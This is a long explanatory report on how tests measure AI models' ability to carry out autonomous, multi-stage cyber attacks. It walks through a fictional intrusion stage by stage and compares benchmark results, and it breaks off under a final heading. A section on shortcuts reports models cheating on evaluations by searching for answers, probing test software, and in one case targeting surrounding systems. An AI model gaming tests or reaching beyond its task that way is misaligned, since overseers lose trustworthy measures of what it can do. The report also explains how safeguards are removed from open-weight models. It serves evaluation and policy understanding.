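# What tests of autonomous AI cyber attacks measure, and why it matters for critical infrastructure

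## What does an autonomous cyber attack involve?

A cyber attack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, or to interfere with the information and services it provides. In an autonomous cyber attack, an AI system chooses and carries out the steps after a person has set the goal. Government institutes, AI developers and academic groups now test how much of this work AI models can do. To understand their results, readers need some vocabulary from computer security, a rough picture of how an intrusion unfolds, and an awareness that different authors use "autonomous" to mean quite different things.

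### Flaws and the means of using them

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's glossary, *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), defines an attack as an attempt, so a failed intrusion still counts. Brooklyn College's lecture notes, *Information Security*, define it more narrowly as an action that harms a system. The broader definition suits AI testing better because testers also record failed attempts.

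Most attacks depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software, configuration or design that lets someone do what the system should forbid. NIST, the US standards institute, also counts weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, adds that vulnerabilities can arise at any stage from design to deployment. So a well-written program can still be vulnerable if whoever installed it left an administrator's account open to everyone.

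An exploit is a working method for using a vulnerability to gain access or control. Building an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw, and it can be much harder, because many flaws crash a program without giving an attacker anything useful.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists yet. NIST's *zero day attack* entry refers to a previously unknown vulnerability, but Red Hat, a software company, notes that people use "zero-day" for both unpatched flaws and unpublished ones, and warns that the term has no strict definition. The difference matters when judging claims about an AI system, because finding a flaw unknown to the maker is more impressive than using an unpatched one that other people may have already discovered.

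### Agents, budgets and safeguards

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model issues an action, such as running a program, software returns the result, and the model decides what to do next. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, describes agentic models as ones that can perceive, reason, plan and act independently towards specific goals. However, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

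Models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that are often shorter than a word. A token budget limits how much a model can work on one attempt by capping the text it may read and write. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a cap of 2.5 million tokens for each short task and up to 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. AISI keeps the smaller cap low so that it can compare old models with new ones, and accepts that this understates what recent models can do. A model that fails within its budget might therefore still succeed with a larger one.

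Model safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, classifiers screen for dangerous material, monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of use, and the developer can ban users. Most of these work only if the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor it. They can often easily reverse its refusal training too, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers may also switch safeguards off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI's evaluation of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, ran with cyber safeguards disabled. Such a test measures what the model can do, which may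 be more than an ordinary customer could get it to do.

### One attack, stage by stage

An attacker wants the customer database of Oxmere Foods, a fictional distributor with 300 staff, a website for suppliers, an office network and a refrigerated warehouse.

Security specialists often call the steps an attacker must take a "kill chain". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also uses the term in its guidance on modelling threats. The non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour that groups actions under "tactics". A tactic names the reason for an action rather than the method, and the same approach works for Oxmere.

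The attacker starts outside Oxmere's network, knowing little more than the company's name. It has to learn which of Oxmere's machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works at the company. CISA notes that an adversary can use such information to plan the entry, choose later objectives, and guide further information-gathering. In this case, the attacker finds a supplier website that runs on out-of-date software.

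The attacker needs that discovery to get in, because an exploit works against a particular flaw on a particular machine. The old software has a known vulnerability, which the attacker uses to take control of the server behind the website. But the server holds no customer records, and the account that runs the website can do very little.

The attacker now needs credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to prove their identity. Many are stored on machines inside the network, so the attacker needs the foothold from the previous stage to look for them. Suppose a technician logged in to the server last month and left a usable credential behind. The attacker can use it to pose as a member of staff, though a fairly junior one.

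Next, the attacker tries to gain higher rights, such as an administrator's, because an ordinary account cannot read other people's files or change security settings. The attacker might use a more powerful credential or exploit a second vulnerability, this time on a machine they already control. An administrator can usually see more credentials, which may open further accounts, so a real intruder may gather credentials and gain higher rights several times.

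The database is on another part of the network, which the website server can't reach directly. To move between machines, which specialists call lateral movement, the attacker needs credentials that the next machine will accept and some knowledge of how the network is connected. The attacker therefore repeats the first step, finding out what is there, this time from inside the network. After two or three moves, the attacker reaches the machine that holds the customer records, and needs permission to read them before copying them and leaving.

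ATT&CK lists other purposes that Oxmere's story leaves out, such as preparing resources before the attack and maintaining a foothold once inside. The attacker also has to keep communicating with the machines it controls, or the operation stops.

An attacker may have goals other than stealing records. Oxmere's email, orders and customer database are part of its information technology (IT), the computers and networks that store, process and send information. Its warehouse refrigeration depends on operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as pumps, turbines and switches. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or essential services, such as power, water, health and transport. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes the ageing control systems of municipal water systems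 and electric utilities among the fragile systems that need help. An intruder in the office network may be able to reach such controllers, depending on how the organisation has connected its IT and OT.

### Why dependence between stages matters

The Oxmere attack is "multi-stage" because each stage uses something an earlier one produced. The attacker needs the foothold to find credentials and the credentials to reach the database, so a person could be excellent at five of the six stages and still get nothing.

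Real intrusions are longer than this sketch. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, they chain dozens of steps across several machines and network segments, and take human experts many hours, days or weeks. A long attack can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is likely to, as some invented numbers show. If an attack has 30 steps, and each try is independent and has a 90% chance of success, an attacker with one try per step has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of finishing. A second try at every step raises the success rate per step to 99% and the chance of finishing to about 74%.

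Those percentages are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed, because real steps are not independent and a blocked attacker can often find another route. They still suggest that recovering from mistakes matters a great deal in a long attack, which is one reason researchers measure capability by the length of task a model can finish. They also suggest that a defender gains a lot by noticing the first failed attempt and shutting the attacker out before the second.

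### How much of the attack the AI carries out

AI can play a small or large part in an attack like this. At the low end, a human attacker runs every command but asks a model questions, such as what an error message means or which of two approaches looks more promising. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper that adapts the levels of driving automation to security work, classifies this as Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning that the AI helps with planning while humans execute.

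A human attacker can hand whole stages to an agent. The attacker tells it to find out what Oxmere exposes, reads the answer, then tells it to try the supplier website. The agent may take hundreds of actions within a stage, but the attacker still connects the stages and judges when a line of attack is hopeless.

The human can instead give the agent only the goal, Oxmere's customer database, and leave the rest to it. The agent then selects the stages, works out why steps failed and changes course without further human input. "Autonomous" refers to this way of working. It does not mean that the AI decided to attack Oxmere, or that nobody is responsible.

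Definitions of "autonomous" differ on how much independence a system needs. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which deals with systems that states deploy, counts a system as autonomous if it picks its targets from a permitted set and decides what to do to them, with no person approving each engagement as it happens. *Cybersecurity AI* sets a far higher bar for its Level 5, which requires the AI to handle all cybersecurity tasks, in all conditions, with no human intervention. An agent that broke into one network unaided would fall far short of that. Two writers can therefore agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous. Most tests examine only part of what the weapons definition covers. AISI directs the model at a particular simulated network and gives it access, so the model chooses its steps but not its target.

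An investigator cannot always tell how autonomous an attack was from a list of what happened. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says this of an espionage campaign that it disrupted in November 2025. The campaign used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors do, but it stood out because an AI agent orchestrated them, and ATT&CK has no entry for this yet. The intrusion at Oxmere could leave much the same traces whether a person or an agent had chosen each step.

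Autonomy matters mainly because it reduces the skilled labour an attack requires. If a skilled person must read each result and pick the next stage, the number of intrusions a group can run depends on how many such people it has. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to attack one of its simulated corporate networks, so five experts working 40-hour weeks could manage ten such attacks a week. A group with an autonomous agent can run as many copies as it can pay for. In its study of open-weight models, AISI put the price of a 100-million-token run on a simulated network at roughly $85 for two Claude models released in November 2025 and February 2026. A thousand attempts would therefore cost around $85,000, whether or not any of them worked.

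Attackers also need less skill. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's NCSC judges it highly likely that the spread of AI-enabled tools will enable a wider range of state and non-state actors to carry out intrusions. An attacker still needs a capable model that will cooperate, a vulnerable target, and a way to profit from what the agent obtains.

### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about AI and cyber attacks comes from narrow tasks, cyber ranges and observed attacks, and a success means something different in each.

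A narrow task is a self-contained test of one cyber skill. Many are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", so scoring needs no human judgement. AISI has a suite of 96 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest correspond to ten or more years' experience. At Oxmere, a narrow task might involve only exploiting the flaw in the supplier website. The model would not have to find the server first or use the access afterwards.

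A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a whole attack can take place. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of security tests for AI agents, distinguishes ranges from separate challenges because an agent in a range has to coordinate the steps of an attack as well as carry out each one. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the institute began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag tasks lacked realism and complexity, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

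Ranges can still leave out much of a real attack. Those that AISI used to compare open and closed models start at initial network access, so they largely exclude learning what a company exposes and getting in. They also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. When a model stalls halfway, it may lack the skill for that step or be unable to sustain a long operation, and AISI says the record of completed steps isn't enough to tell which.

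Observed attacks target real organisations with the defences they had at the time. Information about these attacks comes from victims, security firms, government agencies and AI developers who catch customers misusing their models. Anthropic's analysis of misuse, for example, draws on 13,873 observations of malicious activity. However, no tester controls the conditions, and investigators have to reconstruct afterwards how much the AI contributed. A developer can monitor its own service but not an open-weight model running on an attacker's hardware. Failed attempts often go unreported or unnoticed, so it is very difficult to work out a success rate from the known cases.

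## What do tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities measure?

The attacker at Oxmere got in through a flaw in the supplier website. Researchers test four abilities relevant to that step: recognising a flaw in code, triggering a flaw that someone else has described, building a working exploit for it, and finding a flaw that nobody has reported. A model can be good at one of these and very bad at another. Testers also give the model different material for each, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the model received and what it had to produce.

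### Recognising a flaw in code

In a test of recognising flaws, the model only has to point to the flaw. Testers give it the code and ask a question with a definite answer, such as which file contains the flaw, and a program compares the reply with an answer key.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses questions like this to break up capture-the-flag tasks. It contains 40 tasks from four competitions, in areas including web security, cryptography and forensics. Normally the model gets a short description and some files, and scores 1 if it recovers the hidden string and 0 if it doesn't. In one example, the files contain a dummy string and only the running server holds the real one, so the model has to carry out the attack as well as understand it.

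A score of zero doesn't show whether the model missed the flaw or found it but couldn't exploit it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a guided mode, in which the model answers several smaller questions before the final one. In this mode, OpenAI's GPT-4o got four of five answers right on the example task, including the hidden string. It failed to name the file that contained the main flaw, but the next question named that file, which let the model continue. Guided scores help show where a model gets stuck, but a real attacker wouldn't be given the name of the right file partway through.

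General knowledge of security is an even weaker guide to what a model can do in practice. The models in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* scored about 70% on knowledge questions but 20–40% in multi-step contests where they had to attack opponents while defending their own systems.

### Triggering a known flaw

Triggering a flaw means making the program misbehave in the way the flaw allows. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs many random inputs and records the inputs that expose a fault.

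The model receives the source code from before the repair, a short description of the flaw, and a copy of the program to experiment on. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code, so the model has to work out how an input would travel through the program to reach the faulty part.

The scoring program then runs that input on the old and repaired versions of the software. To pass, the input must crash the old version but not the repaired one. If both crash, the model has probably triggered a different flaw or found a gap in the repair. Both versions include extra checks that stop the program when it misuses memory, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

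Wang and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the model. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced only 3.5% of the flaws without a description, but did far better when it had a description and either a record of the original crash or the repair itself. Readers therefore need to know the information level to interpret a CyberGym score.

Because CyberGym checks for crashes, it is mainly limited to memory errors in C and C++ programs. Suppose a mistake in Oxmere's website lets any supplier read every other supplier's invoices. That is a serious vulnerability, but a test like this couldn't score it because nothing crashes.

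### Building a working exploit

Taking control of a program is much harder than crashing it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures the gap between the two on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives a description of the flaw, the fix, the source code and debugging tools, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action, to build an exploit that takes control of the engine.

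The test gives credit for 16 capabilities in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model only has to make the engine run the faulty code. In the next three, it has to trigger the flaw, gain limited control over memory inside a protective barrier called a sandbox, and then extend that control beyond the sandbox. In the top tier, it has to redirect the program and run code of its own choosing.

A program checks each of these by making the exploit demonstrate it. To test control over memory, the program places a random number somewhere and checks whether the exploit can fetch it. To show the highest capability, the exploit must use a random string in an action that ordinary web-page code can't perform. The exploit must work in all three rounds, each with new random values, so one that happens to fit a single set of values fails.

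In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws, gained limited control on 13, got beyond the sandbox on two, and ran its own code on none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 triggered 24 and gained limited control on 12, but never got beyond the sandbox or ran its own code. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, triggered 37, gained limited control on 35, got beyond the sandbox on 21, and ran its own code on 18. If the test had measured only triggering, GPT-5.5 would have looked somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, and the results would not have shown that Mythos Preview was the only one of the three to run its own code.

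*ExploitGym* (2026) tests exploit-building on a wider range of software: ordinary programs, V8, and the kernel (the core of an operating system). It has 898 tasks, according to Lee and Brumley. In the V8 tasks, an exploit succeeds if it gets a helper program to print a secret string. Lee and Brumley point out that this check accepts some easier routes that fall short of an attack on a real browser. Their own check is stricter, but it also rejects some exploits that do run the attacker's code. They recommend the *ExploitGym* check for counting how many flaws can lead to any code execution.

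### Finding an unknown flaw

In this type of test, the model receives the software but no hint about what is wrong with it. Testers can still score the results automatically by using a flaw that they know about but the model doesn't. Without a description, GPT-4.1 found and triggered five of 142 CyberGym flaws that became public after its training data ended.

Testers can instead have models search current software for flaws that the testers themselves don't know about. Wang and colleagues ran two models on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct zero-days. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes and seven zero-days. Software could detect the crashes, but people had to work out their causes, remove duplicates and check that the flaws were new. Nobody knows how many flaws the projects contained, so these counts can't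 be converted into success rates.

More recent tests combine discovery with other tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 real flaws in 139 projects to test whether agents can find a flaw, trigger it and write a repair. The FrontierCyber tests, from the security testing company Irregular, are more realistic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes them as using off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no route set in advance.

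Human experts can also direct or judge the search. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working exploits from them. In one case, opening a file in the browser was enough to let the model's exploit run commands on the underlying computer. Such findings are stronger evidence of real-world ability than recovering a hidden string, but they are harder to compare across models, and these come from the model's developer.

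### The UK institute's four tiers

AISI's suite of 95 or 96 narrow tasks (AISI has given both figures) mixes several of these abilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists the skills as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation. The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the advanced tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Those tasks include developing exploits for memory flaws and unpacking disguised malware.

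The four tiers, from easiest to hardest, are technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice tasks with less than a year of experience. In its April 2026 evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI averaged each model's results on the practitioner and expert tasks over five attempts, with up to 50 million tokens for each attempt. It allowed 2.5 million tokens on the two easier tiers.

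An expert-tier pass rate therefore measures how often a model recovers the string across tasks that require different skills. Two models with the same rate might have different strengths, one in cryptography and the other in building exploits, and only the second would be much use against Oxmere's website.

### How attempts become a score

Suppose a tester builds a copy of that website, hides a string behind the flaw, and gives a model five attempts. The model recovers the string on the second and fifth attempts. Its average pass rate for the task is two out of five, or 40%. To score a whole suite, the tester averages the pass rates for all the tasks.

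The tester might instead give the model full marks if it succeeds at least once. The two methods can give very different impressions. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, in three attempts and about 92% in five.

ExploitBench's headline figures use the best of three attempts because Lee and Brumley want to find out what a model can do at all. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two attempts out of three. An attacker who can retry in private may care most about the best attempt, but the average matters more if each failure risks alerting a defender.

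A suite average also doesn't show how successes are spread across the tasks. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 50%, and so does one that solves each task on half of its attempts. With enough attempts, the second model can solve every task, while the first still solves only half.

In these tests, a wrong answer usually carries no penalty, but in open-ended discovery somebody has to check what the model reports. Suppose the tester now removes the hidden string and asks two models to list every flaw in the website's code. Model A files 40 reports, which describe four real flaws. Model B files five reports, which describe three. If each report takes two hours to check, checking takes 80 hours for Model A, or 20 hours per real flaw, and 10 hours for Model B, or a little over three hours per real flaw. Many organisations would prefer Model B even though it finds one fewer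 flaw.

Requiring a crash removes reports of flaws that the model imagined, but some manual checking remains, as it did for GPT-5's 56 crashes. A discovery claim is therefore much easier to judge if it gives both the number of reports people had to examine and the number of flaws they confirmed.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Date | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cybench | Without guidance, models solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes | Zhang and colleagues |
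| 2025 | CyberGym, with a description of the flaw | Claude Sonnet 4: 17.9%; GPT-5: 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| April 2026 | AISI expert tier | Mythos Preview: 73% | AISI |
| Spring 2026 | AISI expert tier | GPT-5.5: 71.4%; Mythos Preview: 68.6%; GPT-5.4: 52.4%; Opus 4.7: 48.6% | Digital Watch |
| May 2026 | ExploitBench, running own code | Mythos Preview: 18 of 41 flaws; GPT-5.5: none | Lee and Brumley |
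| September 2026 | ExploitBench, run by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 78.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 100% | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* |
| September 2026 | ExploitGym, run by OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol: 30.3%; GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% | OpenAI |

According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and about a year later two models were passing around 70% of the time. Small differences between scores are less informative. Mythos Preview has two expert-tier scores that are 4.4 points apart, so GPT-5.5's 2.8-point lead is weak evidence that it is the stronger model.

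The ExploitBench results can't all be compared directly either. OpenAI's score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be a share of 41 flaws, because 32 flaws would be 78.0% and 33 would be 80.5%. OpenAI must have calculated its score differently from Lee and Brumley or used a different set of flaws. Comparing that score with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41 flaws (44%) therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly twice as capable.

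Tests with similar names can produce very different scores. GPT-6 Astra scores 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on *ExploitGym*, though both test whether a model can exploit known flaws. ExploitBench covers one browser engine, V8, while *ExploitGym* includes the operating-system kernel and many ordinary programs, and the two are scored differently. The perfect score is impressive, but it shows only that Astra can exploit a particular set of V8 flaws under OpenAI's test conditions, not that exploit development is a solved problem.

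Scores also depend on the model's settings, tools and prompts. GPT-5 scored 7.7% on the CyberGym sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 failed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws with the standard tool, but succeeded on one with OpenAI's command-line tool. Lee and Brumley also gave models prompts partway through, such as a warning that time was running out. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 22 flaws, up from 13, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended early with technical errors.

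### Memorised answers and shortcuts

Language models learn from public text, which may include the vulnerabilities used in a test, their fixes and even complete solutions. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated score can reflect memory as well as skill, and it is hard for outsiders to separate the two.

One way to check whether models benefit from having seen the flaws in training is to compare their results on flaws that became public before and after their training data ended. Wang and colleagues did this for four models and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. This is reassuring, but the newer groups were small. GPT-4.1 dropped from 9.7% to 5.6%, with only eight successes among the 142 newer flaws, and a sample of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. The result also applies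 only to those four models, not to later ones whose training data may include CyberGym itself.

OpenAI had the same worry about GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, so it ran a second test with 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra ran its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on these flaws and used far fewer tokens. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an exploit.

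Prior exposure is a poor explanation for that last result, since nobody had published those two flaws. The newer test makes it hard to argue that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol comes mainly from memory. It doesn't show that Astra would have scored 100% on ExploitBench without contamination. The sample is also small, with 20 flaws in a single engine, and OpenAI chose and scored it itself. Astra may also have learned a great deal about V8 from older flaws, but human specialists do that too, and that knowledge would help in a real attack.

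Models can also get the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. A scoring program that checks only for the hidden string gives an answer obtained this way the same score as a legitimate one. AISI therefore reads the records of its capability tests by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published results.

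OpenAI checked for the same behaviour by setting traps in a simulated version of *ExploitGym*'s hardest tasks. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, according to OpenAI, while Astra never did. On this evidence, cheating is unlikely to explain Astra's higher *ExploitGym* score, although the traps only cover the shortcuts that OpenAI thought to include.

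### What a saturated test can't show

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. The best result on ExploitBench rose from 18 of 41 flaws in May 2026 to a perfect score in September. If OpenAI's next model also gets 100%, ExploitBench won't show whether it is slightly better than Astra or ten times better. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra may also be larger than it looks, because no model could have scored more than 21.5 points above GPT-5.6 Sol.

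AISI has run into this with the six longest tasks in its narrow suite, each of which it estimates would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Yet GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert-tier tasks, so a test's longest tasks can become too easy to measure further improvement while some of its other tasks remain difficult.

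Testers can still learn a little from a saturated test by tightening its limits, such as the number of tokens a model may use. Two models that both score 100% may need very different numbers of tokens, which affects what an attack would cost. Testers can also see when a cheaper or open-weight model catches up. But to learn what the best models can't do, they need harder tasks. AISI, for example, plans to add defenders and security tools to its simulated networks.

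### Why single skills don't add up to an attack

A narrow task leaves out the steps before and after the exploit. The tester also supplies the relevant files and confirms that a solution exists, which a real attacker can't count on.

Even within ExploitBench, partial scores don't prove that a model can combine capabilities in one exploit. Only the top capability requires a complete, working exploit. The grader adds up everything the model demonstrates during an attempt, and the headline result combines three attempts. A model can therefore get credit for reading memory in one submission and writing to it in another, without doing both in the same exploit.

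Irregular has tested the same models on separate skills and on longer scenarios. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on single tasks in network attack and in vulnerability research and exploitation. It averaged 59% on ten long scenarios, though it completed nine of them at least once. It scored 52% on evasion tasks, so weakness in that skill may explain some of its failures on the long scenarios.

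GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the network tasks and 85% on vulnerability research and exploitation, but averaged only 27% on the long scenarios. Astra more than doubled that average, though its gains on the single tasks were much smaller and it barely improved on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51%. The narrow scores were therefore of little use in predicting such a large jump on the long scenarios.

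## What does completing a simulated multi-stage attack show?

In a cyber range, the model has to work out for itself where to look, whereas in a narrow task the tester has already decided this. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed one of its ranges from start to finish for the first time. The significance of that result depends on how AISI built the range and scored the attempts.

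### From separate skills to a whole attack

Suppose a tester copies Oxmere's whole network, instead of just its supplier website, and tells a model to fetch the customer database. The model finds 20 machines, with nothing to show which to attack first. It picks one, tries 200 actions and makes no progress. That would probably end the attempt in a narrow task, but in a range the model can switch to another machine, though it first has to recognise that it's stuck.

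The model also has to keep track of what it has found. It might find a password on the second machine that it can't use until it reaches the ninth. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long attack soon exceeds that limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software for AISI's agents replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes, a technique known as context compaction. If the summary leaves out the password, the model may have to find it again, or may not look for it because it has no record of having found it.

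Scores on narrow tasks are a poor guide to how well a model carries out a multi-stage attack. On AISI's narrow tasks, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older than Opus 4.5 and was never among the leading models for cyber attacks. AISI treats comparisons on its ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was still clearly behind Opus 4.5 when it had to combine separate skills.

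### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. At Oxmere, finding out what software the website runs might be a step, and taking control of the server behind it might be a milestone.

The model must first find out which machines and services it can reach. It must then exploit weaknesses to take control of some of them, steal credentials, and use those to move to machines it couldn't reach before. At some points it must also reverse-engineer a program and, in later steps, establish further access. The objective is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database, and the final milestone is full control of the network.

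AISI's designers chose the machines, services and vulnerabilities along this route and arranged them so that each part of the attack opens up the next. The model starts with access to the network, which makes this an assumed-compromise test, but according to The Decoder it has no credentials. At Oxmere, this would be like plugging a laptop into the office network without a staff account.

The model has standard security tools. McFadyen and colleagues say the software reports to the model whether it has completed the whole task, but not whether it has made partial progress. A model at step 16 therefore gets no confirmation that it is halfway, or even on the right route.

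An agent can reach the cap of 100 million tokens per attempt in fairly few actions, because it rereads its record of the attack before each one and all of that reading counts. If the record averages 100,000 tokens, the cap allows about 1,000 actions.

AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes per attempt and the share of attempts in which it completes all 32.

### How the token budget changes the result

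No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. A tester who had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

Splitting a large budget could also have misled the same tester. A hundred million tokens can go to one long attempt or to ten attempts of 10 million each. Ten short attempts can work well on a small task, because each is a new chance to find the right idea. On The Last Ones, ten short attempts would have produced no completions, while a single long attempt gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview roughly a three-in-ten chance of finishing.

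Long attacks need large token budgets partly because they involve more work. AISI compared its narrow tasks with software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, and found that tasks which take people longer also take agents more tokens. This was true even of the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, so it isn't just a result of models wasting effort. A low token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A model that runs out of tokens at step 12 gets the same score as one that gets stuck there.

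Researchers usually plot progress against the token budget on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 million to 10 million tokens takes up as much of the chart as going from 10 million to 100 million. A straight line on this chart means each tenfold increase in budget adds about the same number of steps. If the line is still rising at the budget cap, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

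Extra tokens help some models much more than others. In AISI's chart, as The Decoder describes it, older models such as GPT-4o stop improving early, while the newest ones improve rapidly after the first million tokens. Folkerts and colleagues, who studied the range for AISI and the security testing company Irregular, also found that differences between leading models often become clearer at large token budgets, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

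McFadyen and colleagues reused the data from the range to check whether five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. They counted a model as having levelled off if, between 50 million and 100 million tokens, it improved at a rate of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. That standard is strict for a 32-step range, because with five attempts per model, one extra step in one attempt would be enough for a model to count as still improving.

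Three of the five models, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were still improving. The oldest and newest, Sonnet 4.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview, had levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think they levelled off for opposite reasons. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, so more tokens didn't help. The later Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, and any attempt that had already completed the range had no steps left to gain. The first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at the cap, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

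Using budgets this large is fairly cheap. AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt costs $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But a low price helps only if the model can make use of the tokens. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

### The first full completions

Models improved quickly on The Last Ones even when the budget stayed the same. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, got about as far as GLM-5.2 later did, which suggests an average of around 11 steps. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. Mythos Preview, announced in April, averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the range, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

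Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the range, succeeding in two of ten attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview, which completed the same range in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, an industrial simulation called Cooling Tower. A developer can therefore substantially improve a model's attack capability without announcing a new model, so a test of one checkpoint can soon be out of date.

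In the May results, GPT-5.5 also has three completions out of ten, rather than two. AISI doesn't explain the change. It may have tested a different version, because The Decoder's caption for AISI's chart names the model as "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although AISI's own text says GPT-5.5. AISI may also have run the same model again and had slightly better luck. A model with a true success rate of 25% would complete two attempts out of ten 28% of the time, and three out of ten 25% of the time. Chance could therefore explain the change, and it would be a mistake to read it as an improvement.

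Later models have gone further. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, in the comparison that AISI published with its open-weight results.

### Average steps and full completions

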